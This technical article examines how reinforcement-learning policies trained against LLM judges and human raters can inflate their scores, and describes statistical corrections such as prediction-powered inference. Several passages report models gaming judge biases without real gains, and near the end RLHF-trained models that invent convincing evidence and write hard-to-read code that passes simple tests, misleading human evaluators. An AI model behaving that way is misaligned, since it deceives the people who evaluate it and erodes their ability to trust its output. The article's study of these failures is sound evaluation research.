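Some gains from rubric training remain when responses are graded on different criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) still found gains with two judges that never saw the rubric, one of them from a different model family than the training judge. Both judges had a correct answer to compare with, which makes this a stronger check than asking for an overall preference.

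### Following both scores during training

If two judges disagree about a finished model, one of them may just be more lenient. Yang and colleagues therefore graded their policies with two judges every 20 steps, to find the point where the scores separate. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Anthropic looked for the same point in its 2022 split-data test, but here the judges come from different developers. The test questions also came with rubrics that the policy had not trained on.

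For a medical policy with 8 billion parameters, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference judge's score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias can't produce this pattern. If Q is the true quality of the answers, and the two judges overrate it by fixed amounts a and b, then:

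gap = (Q + a) − (Q + b) = a − b

The gap may be large, but it stays the same however much Q changes.

A real judge can wrongly reject criteria as well as wrongly credit them. Suppose the training judge credits 95% of the criteria that an answer meets and 15% of those it doesn't, while a stricter reference judge credits 50% and 10%. If the policy improves from meeting 30% of criteria to meeting 60%, the training judge's score rises from 39% to 63% and the reference judge's from 22% to 34%. The gap between their scores grows from 17 to 29 points, although the improvement is real and neither judge has changed.

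If both judges credit met criteria more often than unmet ones, fixed error rates like these can't make their scores move in opposite directions. A falling reference score is therefore a much better warning than a widening gap.

Developers can also use the reference score to choose which version to keep. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. When they left out about half, the average reference score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the policy trained on the full rubric had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%. Although luck slightly inflates those peaks, keeping the best version would have helped more than changing the reward and training to the end.

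Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose when to stop training without a second judge. They showed the policy the rubric while it wrote answers, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was hidden. This difference shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The method can't detect faulty criteria because it depends on the same rubric.

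### Does the reference judge's bias stay constant?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if the reference judge's errors change as the policy changes. A judge's average bias can grow even if the judge itself never changes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as:

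score = true quality + bias for this answer + random error

Eight experiments each gave a judge a known bias by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of answers with a particular feature, such as self-praise. In six of them, the average bonus rose as the policy produced the feature more often, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, the policy didn't learn to exploit the bonus.

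A reference judge with the same preference would also overrate the policy more as the feature spread. The change in the gap between the two judges' scores equals the change in the training judge's bias minus the change in the reference judge's. If the gap widens by 15 points, the training judge's bias may have risen by 15 points, or the reference judge's may have fallen by 15 because it penalizes the policy's new style. If both biases rise equally, the gap stays the same and the developer gets no warning.

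Judges make different errors on different models' work. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with outcomes that a program could check. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that didn't affect the outcome. On coding tasks, judges accepted more failed solutions from more capable agents. Li compared publicly released agents rather than stages of one training run, but a policy's style can also change during training.

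Correcting a judge's scores using its past error rates can make them less accurate. A standard correction subtracts the judge's false acceptance rate from the judged success rate, then divides by the difference between its acceptance rates for good and bad work. Suppose a judge accepted 60% of an old version's working solutions and 40% of its failed ones, so the divisor is 0.2. If the judge's score for the new version is 4 points too high because the judge's error rates have changed, dividing by 0.2 turns those 4 points into 20. In Li's coding data, reusing the judge's error rates from the old version raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

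*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that when a model's scores from one judge rose without any gain in accuracy, a judge from another developer also accepted more of its wrong answers. A Gemma model was trained on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, and in three of five runs its scores rose but its accuracy did not. A Qwen judge that took no part in the training accepted 35% of wrong answers before training, and 62% and 64% afterward in the two of those three runs where it was tested. When the same Qwen judge had to solve each problem before assessing the answer, it accepted no more than about 1% of those wrong answers. Having the judge solve the problem first helped far more than using a judge from another developer, but it requires a judge that can solve the problem.

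In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found policies whose answers were no better even though both a reference judge and another judge scored them highly.

Other pairs of judges disagree more after training. In the clinical study, the reward came from a model in ByteDance's Doubao family. Another Doubao model credited physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in 27.5% of cases before training and about 45% afterwards. Scores on the held-out criteria fell 8 points under the second Doubao model and 28 points under DeepSeek. This is consistent with family preference, and suggests that a model from the same family as the training judge is a poor choice for the reference judge.

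Two outside judges in the study compared the same science answers without a rubric and reached opposite conclusions. Excluding ties, DeepSeek preferred the trained model about 99% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original about 90% of the time. The study's explanation is that the trained model's answers were more complete but longer, and only DeepSeek judged the added completeness worth the length. A third judge could break the tie, but finding out how much extra length readers will accept for a more complete answer requires asking readers.

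## How many human judgements are still needed?

A developer usually needs at least a few hundred human judgements for each pair of models it compares, and thousands if the models are nearly equal. An automatic judge reduces that number, but usually by less than half. The developer still needs human judgements to measure the judge's errors as well as the models' quality, because those errors change from one model to the next.

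### Correcting the judge

Since more automatic verdicts can't remove a judge's offset, people have to judge some of the same comparisons to measure it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining the two kinds of verdict. For a win rate, it works like this:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on a large set + (human win rate − judge's win rate) on a small labelled set

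Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, called the difference estimator. It works with any judge, including the reward model used to train the policy, as long as the judge wasn't trained on the labels in the small set. The labelled prompts must also be a random sample from the same pool as the rest. If people label only the easy prompts, they measure the judge's offset on those prompts, which may differ from its offset on the whole pool.

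The developer doesn't need to know why the judge is wrong. This is an advantage because correcting for a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make the judge less accurate if people share the preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting a judge for length made its rankings worse on a summarisation benchmark where people also gave longer summaries higher scores.

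### A worked example

Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B on 64% of 5,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts from the same pool, the judge prefers A 65% of the time and people prefer A 57% of the time, with one person judging each prompt. The judge and the people agree on 75% of these prompts, which gives the following counts:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers A | 194 | 34 | 228 |
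| Person prefers B | 66 | 106 | 172 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

The judge overrates A by 8 points on the labelled prompts, so the corrected win rate is 64 + (57 − 65), or 56%.

This estimate is no more precise than the 400 human labels alone. Its standard error depends on how much the human-minus-judge difference varies between prompts, and on how much the judge's own verdicts vary:

corrected estimate: √(0.2436/400 + 0.2304/5,000) = 2.6 points

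human labels alone: √(0.2451/400) = 2.5 points

The difference between the judge's verdict and the person's is 0 when they agree, and +1 or −1 when they don't. If they disagree on a quarter of the prompts, the variance of this difference is about the same as that of the human verdicts (0.2436 against 0.2451). For two models of similar quality, the simple correction therefore helps only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 75% of prompts.

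Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected win rate = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the large set − judge's win rate on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With n labelled prompts and N others, the most precise estimate comes from:

λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts / [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge verdicts]

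The covariance is high when the judge and people tend to prefer the same model on the same prompts. Here it is 194/400 − 0.57 × 0.65 = 0.1145, and the variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The weight is 0.1145 / (1.08 × 0.2275) ≈ 0.47, so the corrected win rate is 57 + 0.47 × (64 − 65) ≈ 56.5%.

The standard error falls to 2.2 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 510 of them, so the 5,000 automatic verdicts improve precision as much as about 110 more human labels would. Running the judge on a million prompts would add the equivalent of only about a dozen more. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, their weight would be close to 0 and the estimate would be almost the same as the human result.

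### Using the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction that increased errors in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* when Li reused an old version's error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it uses two rates from the labelled set. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks A when people prefer A, and specificity is how often it picks B when people prefer B. The corrected win rate is:

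(judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 194/228, or 85%, and specificity is 106/172, or 62%. The formula corrects the judge's 64% to about 55%. Dividing by only 0.47 makes the estimate much less precise than the others, as the table shows.

| Method | Win rate for A | 95% margin of error | Human labels that would give the same precision |
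|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 64% | 1.3 points, ignoring the offset | Not comparable |
| People alone | 57% | 4.9 points | 400 |
| Simple correction | 56% | 5.0 points | About 370 |
| Weighted correction | 56.5% | 4.3 points | About 510 |
| Error-rate correction | 55% | 9.3 points | About 110 |

The judge's own result has the smallest margin of error and is the furthest from the human one.

The error-rate correction does not require the labelled set to have the same win rate as the large set. A developer could label one set of answers and reuse the judge's error rates for later tests, provided those rates stay the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that can allow the error rates to differ between groups of answers.

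Lee and colleagues also asked when this correction works better than using the same number of human labels on their own. If the judge is equally accurate whichever answer people prefer, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for the judge.

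### How many labels a judge can save

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the weighted correction on about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 20 chat models. They treated only a few of the votes as available and used GPT-4o-mini to judge all the comparisons. Adding its judgements made the estimates as precise as they would have been with 20% to 25% more human votes, and for other judges the figure was 20% to 35%. A developer who needed 1,000 votes without a judge would still need about 740 to 830 with one.

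Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this can't be improved much by a cleverer formula. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, the labels can be worth at most this many times their number:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The proof covers any unbiased method that uses yes-or-no verdicts and labels prompts at random. In the example, ρ is about 0.48, so the limit is 1.31 times, or about 523 labels.

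When two models are equally good and the judge has no offset, the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's is twice their agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time then has a ρ of 0.5, and one that agrees 85% of the time has a ρ of 0.7. The table uses these values to show how many human labels a developer needs for a given margin of error, assuming unlimited automatic verdicts.

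| 95% margin of error | People alone | With a judge that agrees 75% of the time | With a judge that agrees 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 384 | 288 | 196 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 800 | 544 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,801 | 1,225 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 7,203 | 4,898 |

The number of human labels needed depends far more on the margin of error than on the automated judge. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, while using a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time reduces the number needed by only about half.

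A judge also can't reach 85% agreement on many chat prompts, because people disagree with one another. In OpenAI's summarisation data, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would have matched a single labeler only about 79% of the time. Even with that ideal judge, each human label would be worth only about 1.5 human labels used alone.

Collecting several opinions on each prompt, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed. An estimate of how often a person prefers one model is more precise with 400 prompts and one rater each than with 133 prompts and three raters each.

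Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit for evaluating new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 88% of those answers correctly. The judge's mistakes, at 12% of answers, then outnumber the model's wrong answers, at 10%.

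The limit assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, and it doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two times to four times. The limit also doesn't cover the worked example, where the judge agrees with people 75% of the time and model A wins only 57% of the time. The reduction in human judgements there is small because the correlation is low.

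Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible gain was below two in nearly all of their experiments. With yes-or-no verdicts, the exception was on MMLU, where strong judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain somewhat, because a 51% preference then counted for less than a 99% one. The Bradley–Terry formula can convert a reward model's scores into such probabilities.

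### Why each new model needs new labels

A judge's offset depends on which models' answers it is comparing. If a developer measures the offset for one version of a chat model and subtracts it from the next version's result, the correction may be wrong and can even favour the worse version.

Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which every tested model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets those 80 and 10 others right. The judge marks an answer as correct when it matches its own, so it rejects a model's answer exactly when the model is right and the judge is wrong.

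| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 85 | 90 |
| Judge's score | 95 | 90 |
| Correction needed | −10 | 0 |
| Score after applying A's correction | 85 | 80 |

The judge ranks the models in the wrong order, and reusing A's correction does not fix the order. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but the problem appears in real rankings too. When Llama 3 70B graded the ten best models on MMLU, their order changed a great deal, although Llama 3 70B scored 79% on the test.

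Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the error caused by reusing a labelled set. Two LLM judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Fiedler used the known correct answers in place of human labels. By those answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead.

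| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Error-rate correction, one labelled set for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Weighted correction, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

Reusing one set of labels multiplied the error by about 2.2 with Mistral Large as the judge and by about 1.6 with Gemma 4 31B, and the confidence intervals still excluded zero. The judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 means the verdicts carry no information) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate labels put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead, so a correction can't fully make up for a judge this poor.

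A developer can test whether the error rates are stable before sharing them, but the test needs labels for each model, so much of the saving in labels is lost. The shared correction can still mislead when the test finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the judges' error rates did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and to say whether the models shared a labelled set.

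Replacing the judge takes much less work than replacing the chat model, because the human verdicts on the old answers remain valid. The developer only has to run the new judge on the same labelled set.

At Lambert's price of $1 or more per human preference, 400 new labels cost at least $400, and collecting that many for each of 30 versions of a chat model would cost at least $12,000. Expert labels are more expensive and can be hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relies on experienced evaluators, notes that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. A new group of experts would give different numbers, so the developer would have to repeat the study for the old models too.

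### When people are a poor standard

All of these corrections assume that the human verdicts are right, so a corrected win rate will reproduce any consistent mistake the raters make.

In 2019, before its better-known summarisation work, OpenAI hired labelers through Scale AI to choose between summaries, trained a model on their choices, and then used the same pool of labelers to evaluate it (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). The team called this "perilous", because a good result shows only that the model has learned to please those labelers, not that their judgements capture what the developer wants.

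The labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. They preferred the output of a program that copied the first three sentences even more often, for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries of each kind and found 26 and 29 accurate, while models that paraphrased made far more mistakes. The researchers had also instructed labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had given them no guidance on copying. Still, they had wanted a model that could write its own summaries, and they suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Another 10,000 judgements from the same labelers would only have measured their preference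 for copying more precisely.

Training a model can also make people worse at judging its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote programs. Hired evaluators had 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

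After RLHF, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted the model's answers on items it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
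| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often, and the coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

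The time limits probably made the problem worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes, so people had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Raters with more time might have caught more errors. But ordinary raters of chat answers often work quickly too, and they usually have no answer key to check their judgements against.

The problem was the reward more than RLHF itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. A program or an answer key is therefore a better standard than a rater's opinion when it can check the result.

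For other tasks, a developer can use raters who did not supply the training labels, give them more time, and have experts check a random sample of their work. The same formulas and limits then apply, with the raters in place of the automatic judge and the experts in place of the raters. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results cover poorly instructed crowdworkers as well as language models. If the crowdworkers are right less often than the model they are judging, even an unlimited number of their verdicts can at most double the value of the expert labels.
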